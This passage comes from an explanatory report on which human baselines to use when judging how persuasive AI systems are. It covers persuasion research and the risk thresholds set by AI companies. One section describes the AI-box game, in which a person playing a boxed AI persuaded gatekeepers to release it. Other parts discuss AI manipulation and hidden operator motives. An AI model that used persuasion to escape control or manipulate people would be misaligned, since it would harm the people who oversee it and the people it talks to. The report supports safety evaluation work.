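Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated the zoo experiment closely and found compliance rates similar to those of 1975, so the low averages do not mean that the original findings were flukes. The averages combine set-ups like that one with others that suit the technique less well, such as requests from a company rather than a good cause. An ordinary persuader can expect results closer to the averages than to those of the zoo experiment, which shows what the technique can do in favourable conditions.

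### People are bad at guessing who will say yes

Research on requests suggests that we would often guess wrong about how well a person would do at persuading someone. Without a human baseline, we might judge an AI persuader against such a guess.

Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, had students each persuade five strangers to fill in a questionnaire. The students guessed beforehand that they would have to approach about 20 people on average, but they needed only about 10. Nearly half of the strangers agreed, while the students had expected roughly a quarter to. Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, has since found the same error with many other requests. In one study she ran with colleagues, students asked strangers to deface what looked like a library book by writing "pickle" in it in pen, and more agreed than the students had predicted.

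Flynn and Lake's explanation is that people who need a favour think mostly about how much trouble it will be for the other person, while the person they ask also thinks about how awkward it would be to refuse.

The predictions about Milgram's experiment fit this explanation well. Before reporting his results, Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale psychology students, who predicted that an average of 1.2% of people would go to 450 volts. In *The Perils of Obedience*, he recalls that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. These guesses would have been reasonable for the version in which participants chose the voltage themselves, where one in 40 went to the maximum. The forecasters seem to have judged what people would want to do and overlooked how hard it is to refuse an experimenter who is in the room.

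People can also overestimate how likely others are to agree to a request. Roghanizad and Bohns (2017), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 people each ask ten strangers to complete a survey, some face to face and some by email. Both groups expected to do about equally well, but the face-to-face requests were 34 times as effective, and the people using email had been far too optimistic. Ignoring an email is much less awkward than walking away from someone who has asked you for help.

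These mistakes are large enough to reverse a comparison between an AI system and a person. Suppose an AI system could approach strangers in person and got 40% of them to fill in Flynn and Lake's questionnaire. Anyone who shared the students' expectations would conclude that it was much more persuasive than a person, even though it had done worse than the students. People overestimate how often human requests succeed by email, so there the same AI system could seem too weak. Most experiments on AI persuasion use text, so researchers can't assume that guesses about human performance will be too low.

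### Hoaxes, cults and the AI-box game

Accounts of extraordinary influence are also a poor substitute for a baseline. From the 1990s until 2004, someone posing as a police officer called dozens of American restaurants and shops and told managers that an employee was a thief. Some managers strip-searched the employee on his instructions. At a McDonald's in Kentucky, staff held a teenage worker in an office for hours while the caller's demands became more abusive.

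The calls show that someone on the telephone can get some people to do terrible things. We don't know how often it works, because we know about the managers who obeyed but have no count of those who hung up. The caller might have succeeded with half of the managers he tried or with one in a hundred.

Fraud has the same problem, and some swindlers make it worse by selecting their targets. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that an absurd story can make a scam more profitable, because most people delete the email and the swindler can spend time on the few who are gullible enough to reply. A high success rate with those few would be little evidence of how the public would respond.

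Counting failed attempts can make a group look less persuasive. Journalists in the 1970s often accused the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies, of brainwashing its recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who had attended the church's residential workshops in Britain, and reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that about nine in ten did not join. The church may have had even less influence over the average person, since everyone at a workshop had been interested enough to go.

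An example from AI safety has similar weaknesses. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI could be kept safely in a "box", able to communicate only by text. They were sure they would never let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text conversation of at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper. He could say anything but could not offer real-world rewards for his release, and both players agreed to keep the conversation secret.

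The first two gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. Unlike the telephone hoaxer, he reported his failures, and his record was three wins in five. With so few games, his true chance of success against similar opponents could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Those opponents were also unusual, since they had volunteered and were interested enough in the question to argue about it. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can check whether he won by argument, by emotional pressure or by some feature of the game.

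The games are still a useful counterexample for anyone who is certain that words alone could never persuade them. But Yudkowsky is a person, so he demonstrated one human's influence over other people. To find out whether an AI system would do better, researchers would need to recruit all gatekeepers the same way, assign them at random to a human or an AI player, and count every game.

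## How do people guard against being misled, and do the same checks work on AI?

Election campaigns and the Unification Church failed to win over most of the people they reached, perhaps partly because people check whom and what to believe. Psychologists call these checks epistemic vigilance. People developed the checks for dealing with other people, and some of them rely on things that an AI system may lack, such as a reputation to lose.

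### Why listeners need checks

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) begins with a conflict of interest between listeners and speakers. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to have some effect on them, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, they could lose more from being misled than they gained from listening. Since people still constantly rely on what others tell them, Sperber and colleagues infer that we must adjust our trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides.

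People can trust others and still be vigilant. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We trust other pedestrians not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going, usually unconsciously, and watch more closely when someone behaves oddly.

Some checks concern the speaker, who is reliable if she knows the subject (competence) and intends to share what she knows (benevolence). Both can vary with the circumstances. A friend who knows Japanese prints may give good advice about them, except when she is selling one. Judging every case separately takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, though that doesn't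 mean either set was accurate. Even three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been right before.

Other checks concern the message. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall some related beliefs, so he often notices a contradiction without looking for one. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. If Lucy hardly knows him, you will probably ignore her, but if she is his sister, you will probably change your mind about Gil.

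A speaker who expects not to be believed can offer an argument. A listener who already accepts the premises and sees that the conclusion follows doesn't have to trust the speaker. Sperber and colleagues think human reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. They call several of their assumptions speculative, and their evolutionary claims are harder to test than their claims about how people judge speakers and messages.

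### Are people gullible?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people first believe what they are told and check it afterwards, if at all. He and his colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants tended to remember false statements as true when they had been distracted during the signal, as Gilbert had predicted.

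Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic belief. Gilbert's results may therefore apply mainly to claims that don't matter to the listener. There is also evidence that some checking is automatic. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites research in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge, even when their task required them to ignore the contradiction.

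According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. He considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time. Sperber and colleagues had already objected to theories of this type, arguing that people could not notice reasons for suspicion unless they were already watching for them. The disagreement is partly about whether to call that low level of watchfulness trust or vigilance.

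People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of more than 24,000 people who judged whether others were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

These figures help explain why trust is a reasonable default. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are lies. A listener with average accuracy would catch about 5 of them but would also mistake about 35 of the 90 true statements for lies. That listener would be right about 60 times, while someone who believed everything would be right 90 times. In ordinary life, people probably mistake fewer true statements for lies, because participants in the experiments knew that some speakers were lying.

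Most participants behind the 54% figure were judging strangers, with little chance to check the facts or ask anyone else. Outside the laboratory, people often discover lies later, from other evidence or a confession, so the figure doesn't show that they are helpless against deception. It does suggest that people lose little protection when they can't see or hear a persuader, as with a chatbot.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues at length in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to mislead. He prefers the term *open vigilance* because the same mental abilities that protect us from bad information also let us accept good information. He thinks we make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. Part of his evidence is that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns have repeatedly failed to change many minds.

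The small effects of campaign contact fit this view, but they are weak evidence of good judgement, since someone who ignores every campaign will reject true claims along with false ones. A test of vigilance has to measure whether people respond more to good information than to bad. Overall, the evidence suggests that people accept most unimportant statements without much thought and resist claims that conflict with their beliefs, but cannot reliably tell from a stranger's manner whether he is lying.

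### What can people check about an AI?

Reputation works well as a check in small groups, where many people know the speaker directly and talk to one another, so someone who lies may regret it for years. Sperber and colleagues warn that reputations can also spread among people who cannot assess them and accept them because everyone else seems to. A well-known chatbot's reputation spreads partly in this way. Its users can test it on subjects they know, and quiz takers in one experiment did learn to discount an unreliable AI, but much of what people believe about chatbots comes from news reports and advertising. An AI account posing as a person has no reputation, and its operator can replace it if someone exposes it.

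People seem to think AI is better at some subjects than others. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian students whose guidance they would prefer in 30 imaginary situations. The students tended to favour AI for factual questions and people for social ones. But trusting AI less in general may not protect someone from a particular message. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants, in which a misleading article about trickle-down economics influenced people's reasoning whether it was attributed to a person or an AI. A warning about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

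People also consider a speaker's motive, and many think AI has none. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people the same message opposing their view of universal healthcare. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from an expert on the subject. Those who believed it came from ChatGPT thought the source was less biased and less intent on persuading them. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala explains that we often dismiss people on the other side because we assume they only want to win the argument.

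This impression of AI can be badly wrong. A company can instruct an LLM to promote its products, and the customer usually can't see the instruction. A salesman's script is hidden too, but customers know he is there to sell. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* suggests that governments require AI companies to disclose paid endorsements, which would show users the motive behind a recommendation.

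People become more resistant when they are shown that a persuader has a motive or bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception. Each discussed it with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most economists take. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

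Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. People who read that warning also wrote more and argued more. A warning that AI models have biases in no particular direction reduced persuasion less. The motive check can therefore work on an AI, but only when people have a reason to use it, and even then most of the persuasive effect remained. The warning also didn't have to be fair to work, so it would have made people equally suspicious of an accurate chatbot.

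Effort is harder to judge. A long, carefully tailored message, like a candidate's visit to a voter's home, suggests that the sender was willing to spend time on the reader. But a sender can use an LLM to produce thousands of such messages with almost no effort, so their length and care are weak evidence of how much anyone wants to help the reader. Readers who know this can ignore the apparent effort, but they will still give the sender credit for it if they think a person wrote the message.

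LLMs also weaken the link between fluency and competence. Few people can talk fluently and in detail about kidney disease without knowing something about it, so listeners have some reason to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. An LLM writes fluently on nearly any subject, even when it is wrong. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians rated 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions as unsafe. He argues that confident prose makes people less likely to check such answers, but his paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure this effect.

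Finally, people can check whether a speaker's story stays the same. A politician who promises lower taxes in one town and higher spending in the next risks someone comparing the two speeches. Conversations with an AI system are private, so it could give each voter a different story with less risk of exposure. Consistency within a single conversation may also be misleading. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned an LLM's answers to a business case. The harder they challenged it, the harder it defended its original answer. A person who stands firm under questioning risks some damage to her reputation if she is wrong, so listeners have a reason to take her confidence seriously, but the LLM had nothing comparable at stake.

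Checks on the message itself don't depend on who sent it. If a chatbot says Gil is a 22-year-old doctor, you can notice the problem as easily as Lucy does. This check fails when the target knows too little to spot the error, and in the study of expert persuaders, targets often failed to notice inaccurate claims. An AI system can discuss any subject, so it will often discuss ones its target knows little about.

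### Does it matter whether people think they are talking to an AI?

To measure how much these beliefs about the speaker matter, researchers have an LLM write every reply and vary only what they tell people about the source. Comparing a real human persuader with an AI one can't isolate the effect of these beliefs, because the two will also use different arguments.

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments of this kind that he ran with a colleague. In each discussion, an LLM argued against the participant's initial view on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

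Tomaino thinks this happens because people see little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its opinions were fixed in advance or weren't real opinions. When another person disagrees with us, we want to change their mind as well as defend our own view. People felt less urge to persuade an AI, so they thought of fewer objections to what it told them.

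A result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* looks similar but is weaker evidence. People debated with either GPT-4 or another person, then said which they thought it had been. Those who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view. But the experiment didn't assign those beliefs, so some people may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had lost the argument.

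In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o talked to 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. They were told they were talking to either an AI or an "expert", which was meant to suggest a person. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert labels.

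Not everyone in the expert group believed the label. In what they wrote later, 45% showed that they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those doubts could have hidden a real difference, but excluding the people who suspected an AI did not reveal one. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the LLM succeeded because of the facts and evidence it supplied. They also mention a working paper, *Artificial Influence*, in which AI-written corrections of false beliefs were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human expert.

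*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM was clearly more persuasive when people thought it was human. The 554 participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some knew they were discussing it with an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities convincing, the researchers added delays, occasional spelling mistakes and "office hours". A control group talked to an LLM about the fire service. The persuasive effect was 13.8 percentage points with the human label and 7.9 with the AI label.

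Some of that gap may come from how the researchers chose their final sample. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group, but had no equivalent reason to exclude people from the AI-label group. The people who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting in general. If the excluded people had moved only as much as the AI-label group, including them would reduce the gap from about 6 percentage points to about 4.

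Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to work better, partly because they thought people would argue less with a machine. Their participants reported counterarguing slightly more with the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide.

Labels on written messages have made little difference to people's opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points. It rose 1.0 points more when the message was labelled as the work of a human expert than when it was labelled as the work of an expert AI (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9), so the experiment does not rule out a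 small advantage for either label. Labelling a message as AI-written made almost no difference compared with leaving it unlabelled, which is the more useful comparison for a law requiring AI labels.

Earlier research often found that people disliked AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people preferred vaccine messages credited to health authorities and rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can give a message a lower rating and still be influenced by it. The work by Lu and colleagues calls for the same caution, because they mostly measured how willing people were to listen to the other side and found only preliminary evidence that the AI label helped change people's attitudes.

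The four main experiments differed in who the supposed human was and what people discussed:

| Experiment | Supposed human | Subject | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Another participant | Everyday opinions | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Expert | Conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs | No significant difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | Little-known policies | No significant difference |
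| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human |

The choice of human to compare with AI could explain much of the pattern. Another participant has no special knowledge and is easy to argue with, so an AI may seem the better source. An expert's authority could cancel out that advantage. The students and trainees in Ballot and colleagues' experiment had a harmless reason for being there, such as learning to talk about difficult subjects, and participants saw them as more neutral than the AI. Ballot and colleagues accept that this perceived neutrality may explain their result as much as any suspicion of AI does. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT became less persuasive when people thought it favoured the other party, which supports the idea that apparent neutrality matters.

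The subject probably matters too. People may be happy to let a chatbot have the last word on when to exercise but want to know who is advising them about a vaccine. Tomaino's explanation also depends on having someone to argue with, which would help explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no difference with written messages. It does not explain Boissin and colleagues' result, because their participants could argue back. An experiment that varied the supposed human, the subject and the format would show how much each contributes, but nobody has run one yet.

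Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the experiments. The data from Gallegos and colleagues reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage had made people more wary by the time of their own study. If they are right, researchers will have to remeasure the effect of telling people that they are talking to an AI as opinions of AI change.

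## Which people should an AI system be compared with?

The effect of telling people they were talking to an AI seemed to depend partly on whether the alternative was an expert, a trainee or another participant. The choice of comparison matters even more when real people do the persuading. "More persuasive than people" could mean more persuasive than a passer-by or than the best fundraiser in the country, and each claim needs its own human baseline.

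### One result, several verdicts

Suppose a city is about to vote on charging drivers to enter its centre. The campaign for the charge has an AI system discuss it with voters by text message, which raises the yes vote among them by 8 percentage points. The table compares this invented result with some invented alternatives.

| Alternative to the AI system | Effect of the alternative | AI system's advantage |
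|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 3 pp | +5 pp |
| Motivated adult | 5 pp | +3 pp |
| Best of 100 adults | 11 pp | −3 pp |
| Trained campaigner | 8 pp | 0 pp |
| Trained campaigner helped by AI | 10 pp | −2 pp |
| The campaign's existing leaflet | 2 pp | +6 pp |
| Status quo, if nobody else would contact these voters | 0 pp | +8 pp |
| Status quo, if the campaign already uses a similar AI system | 8 pp | 0 pp |

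A journalist could call the AI system superhuman, because it is more than twice as persuasive as a typical adult. A consultant who compared it with trained campaigners would call it human-level. A regulator might conclude that it adds no risk, because the campaign already has an AI system that works equally well.

Real test results can change in the same way. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test of practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A version of o3-mini got 68% of the questions right, which was better than the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs (63%) but worse than the experts' consensus (80%).

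A comparison with typical adults shows whether an AI system is more persuasive than the people someone would ordinarily argue with. This is an easy test for the AI, because most people have never thought much about road charges and gain nothing by winning the argument. A motivated adult, such as a keen supporter of the charge or someone who earns a bonus for each voter won over, is harder to beat. If the AI system beat only the unmotivated people, its advantage might come only from their lack of effort.

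Chess programs are superhuman because they beat the best human players, and an AI persuader would have to meet the same standard. Researchers could test 100 adults and pick the most successful, but that person was probably lucky as well as skilled, and would probably do worse a second time. The best of 10,000 people would also tend to beat the best of 100, so a claim that an AI is superhuman at persuasion has to include the size of the group it was compared with.

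Trained campaigners are the natural comparison for a campaign that is thinking of replacing its staff with AI. But the staff may already use AI to look up facts and draft replies. In the example, a campaigner and the AI system each achieve 8 pp alone, while a campaigner with AI help achieves 10 pp. The campaign would therefore lose 2 pp by replacing her. If she achieved only 8 pp with AI help, she would add nothing to what the AI system achieves alone.

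The leaflet is a useful baseline for a campaign deciding what to send to voters. It is a poor test of whether AI is more persuasive than people, because much of the AI system's 6-point lead might come simply from having a conversation, which a person could also do.

The status quo depends on how many voters someone else would have reached and how persuasive they would have been. Suppose the campaigners have time to talk to 500 voters and the AI system can talk to 10,000. If both raise support by 8 percentage points among the voters they talk to, the campaigners gain 40 votes and the AI system gains 800. An AI system that is no more persuasive than a person in each conversation could therefore decide a close vote. If the campaign already had an equally persuasive AI system talking to the same 10,000 people, the new one would add no votes.

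### What makes someone an expert persuader?

The term "trained professional" doesn't specify what the human persuader was trained in. Several kinds of expert could argue for the road charge. A transport economist knows the subject, including what similar charges did to traffic elsewhere. A champion debater is skilled in argument and can find the weak step in an objection and answer it. A canvasser is skilled with people, and notices that a voter is really worried about driving her mother to hospital and talks about that. A sales agent who works by live chat has practice in the medium, and can keep a stranger's attention with short messages and type them quickly.

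Research on human persuasion gives some support for comparing AI with either the economist or the canvasser. Broockman and Kalla found that more informative campaign messages were more persuasive, and that conversations about immigration had no detectable effect unless people exchanged stories. But a canvasser may lose much of her advantage when she has to type, because requests for help are far less effective by email than in person.

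No profession is likely to combine all four, because people get good at what their jobs require. Economists mostly have to convince other economists, who share their vocabulary and accept their methods. Debaters change subjects each round, so they learn to argue well with little knowledge of the topic. Canvassers practise reading faces and tones of voice, which they can't do in a text conversation. Live-chat agents mostly handle orders and refunds and seldom need to change anyone's mind about politics. Someone who has campaigned for the same cause for twenty years may come closest, but has probably done most of it in person rather than in writing.

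An LLM can discuss traffic data, answer objections and write fluently within seconds, and any one professional will probably lack at least one of these abilities. A debater who lost to it might have argued just as well but known less about traffic. Beating a debater is also a different achievement from beating a canvasser, and researchers have tested AI systems against both.

Job titles are also an imperfect guide to how persuasive people are. A canvasser rarely finds out how a voter voted, so she can repeat the same mistake for years. Salespeople do see their results, but those depend partly on the product and the customers the company sends them. Even among the professional advertisements Swayable tested, some were much more persuasive than others.

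Debating prizes have a different weakness as evidence of persuasiveness. Judges decide which side argued better and try to set aside their own opinions about the motion, whereas a persuader has to change the opinions of people who don't have to listen. A speaker could win by exposing several small errors in the other side's case without persuading an ordinary audience. The surest way to find strong human persuaders is to measure how much each candidate changes people's minds.

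### OpenAI's thresholds and the Reddit test

AI companies have had to choose baselines when deciding which of their models are too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk for persuasion:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or to a conversation with a typical, randomly assigned person |
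| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

OpenAI committed to releasing only models that rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. It still thought human-level persuasion could do harm, and compared a Medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce that could help with scams as well as get-out-the-vote campaigns.

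The levels would have been hard to apply. The Medium level treats an op-ed and a conversation as equivalent, though their effects can differ greatly. A "country-wide change agent" is presumably someone like the leader of a national movement, whose influence comes largely from reputation and followers and would not show up in a conversation with a stranger. The Critical level has no human baseline, since nobody can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

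To test how persuasive its models were, OpenAI used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion and their reasons, others reply with objections, and the person who posted awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company had its models reply to existing posts. Human evaluators then read a post with either an AI or a human reply and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

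OpenAI reported that GPT-4o and o1 scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles, and it defined "clear superhuman performance" as above the 95th. A reply from a model at the 85th percentile had about an 85% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. This does not mean the model is more persuasive than 85% of people. Suppose every member of the forum writes nine careless replies for each careful one. If a model's replies were always better than the careless ones but worse than the careful ones, they would be rated higher than 90% of human replies, even though every member could write better replies by taking care.

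The human replies may have been better than average for the forum. OpenAI describes them as "existing persuasive human responses", and if it chose ones that had won a delta, the models were compared with more persuasive replies than a random sample would have contained. But the evaluators judged arguments written for someone else, and nobody measured whether their own opinions changed. A percentile also doesn't show the size of an advantage, because a model could win most comparisons by a small margin.

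OpenAI used two human baselines for o1. The percentiles compared o1 with the forum's replies, and o1 won more than 80% of those comparisons. The summary also took account of top human writers, whom o1 did not outperform, so OpenAI gave o1 a Medium rating and called its persuasion "human-level". Even a score at the 95th percentile would not show that a model was better than the best people, because one human reply in 20 is above that level by definition.

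The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025 dropped these thresholds and removed persuasion from its tracked categories, which are the dangers the company tests for most closely. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. None of these requires a human baseline, since the limits on campaigning, for example, apply however persuasive the model is.

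The 2025 criteria include a status-quo baseline. A danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools and resources available in, for example, 2021. Those resources included human persuaders, but the comparison also covers scale and cost. An AI system that was no more persuasive than a human volunteer could therefore count as new if it held ten million tailored conversations for the price of a few hundred.

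OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its risk policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI uses human baselines for loss of control. The second of three tiers is for models broadly equivalent to an expert on complex projects, and the third is for models better than the most expert people. OpenAI has set no such tiers for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

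OpenAI's thresholds may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework because of a model's hacking ability rather than its persuasiveness.

### Google DeepMind and European law

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI.

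This is a status-quo baseline, and human persuaders are part of it. Fraudsters and propagandists were already doing harm before generative AI, so only harm beyond theirs counts. A model could cross the threshold by being more manipulative than they are or by reaching more people. But Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for how much beliefs must change for the change to be substantial. A member of the AI policy group GovAI complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability. The company's experiments on manipulation also don't show how a model compares with a human manipulator, because the "non-AI baseline" that King (2026) mentions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* was a set of information cards.

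When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it can also consider what other companies' models can do. If the public already has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk. But this second baseline can shift with each release. Five companies could each release a model slightly more manipulative than the last and truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the total increase over a world without generative AI might be large.

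The EU's AI Act compares a person's decision with the one they would have made without manipulation, rather than comparing AI with human persuaders. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An AI system could therefore break this law even if it were less persuasive than a human fraudster, and one more persuasive than any human could comply if it persuaded people honestly.

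The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Developers define their own risk tiers, so the Code does not set a human baseline either.

### Why not use a representative sample?

A standard human baseline would make results easier to compare across companies and years. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The researchers, who all worked at Google DeepMind, would give AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks would cover ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least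 an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Each AI system would get a percentile for each ability, showing what share of the sample it outperformed.

For persuasion, this would be a good way to measure the typical adult in the first row of the road-charge table, but a poor guide to most of the dangers, because the sample would contain very few swindlers or propagandists. Even if an AI system scored at the 99th percentile, which Burnell and colleagues describe as matching almost anyone in the sample, a country with 50 million adults would still have 500,000 better persuaders, more than enough to staff every election campaign.

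Percentiles also require a reliable score for each person. In a reasoning test, everyone can answer the same questions, but a persuader's score depends on how other people respond. Someone who talked to ten agreeable people could outrank a better persuader who talked to ten stubborn ones. A representative sample of persuaders doesn't solve this problem or settle whom they should try to persuade.

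Burnell and colleagues do not present their tests as a substitute for testing an AI system in the setting where people will use it. For an AI system used to persuade, testing in that setting means comparing it with whoever would otherwise do the persuading, even if beating a champion debater would be more impressive.

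## What has to be kept the same for the comparison to be fair?

Suppose the road-charge campaign tests its AI system against a trained campaigner. Its staff spend weeks refining the AI's instructions, but tell the campaigner the subject only five minutes before her first conversation. If the AI is more persuasive, the campaign will have learned little, because she might have done as well with a day to read up. Other conditions of an experiment can also favour either the AI or the person.

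### Effort and preparation

Comparing an AI system with unmotivated human persuaders makes it look more persuasive than it is. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders chatted with people taking a ten-question quiz and tried to steer them to an assigned answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so both had a reason to take the conversation seriously.

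A bonus is no use to an LLM, whose performance depends on its instructions instead. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to argue by supplying information when the aim was to change opinions, because earlier research had found that this worked best. A careless prompt would have made the AI look weaker than it is. For people, the nearest equivalent to a good prompt is time to prepare and practise, and the human persuaders got very different amounts:

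| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonus | Notice of the topics | Paid research | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | None | None |
| Adults selected by a tournament | £24 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days | None | 3 hours |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Up to £1,000 | 7 days | None | None |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days | About 8 hours | 1.5 hours |

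The table also shows why comparisons between the human groups need caution. If debaters are more persuasive than ordinary adults, part of the difference may come from their eight hours of research or their larger bonuses.

Giving the human persuaders too little preparation exaggerates the AI's advantage, but giving them a lot can hide an advantage that matters in practice. A campaign that gives its volunteers ten minutes of training before they text voters would gain more from an AI system than it would appear to from a comparison with well-prepared debaters.

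### Notes, search and facts about the target

Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, and warned participants that they would exclude anyone who used them. Without the ban on AI tools, the human baseline might partly measure AI, which would hide a real difference. But people can usually look things up at work, while an LLM can always draw on what it learned in training, so the ban on searches probably makes the AI look better than it would against people doing their normal jobs.

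To keep out AI-written text, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing until the target had replied. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

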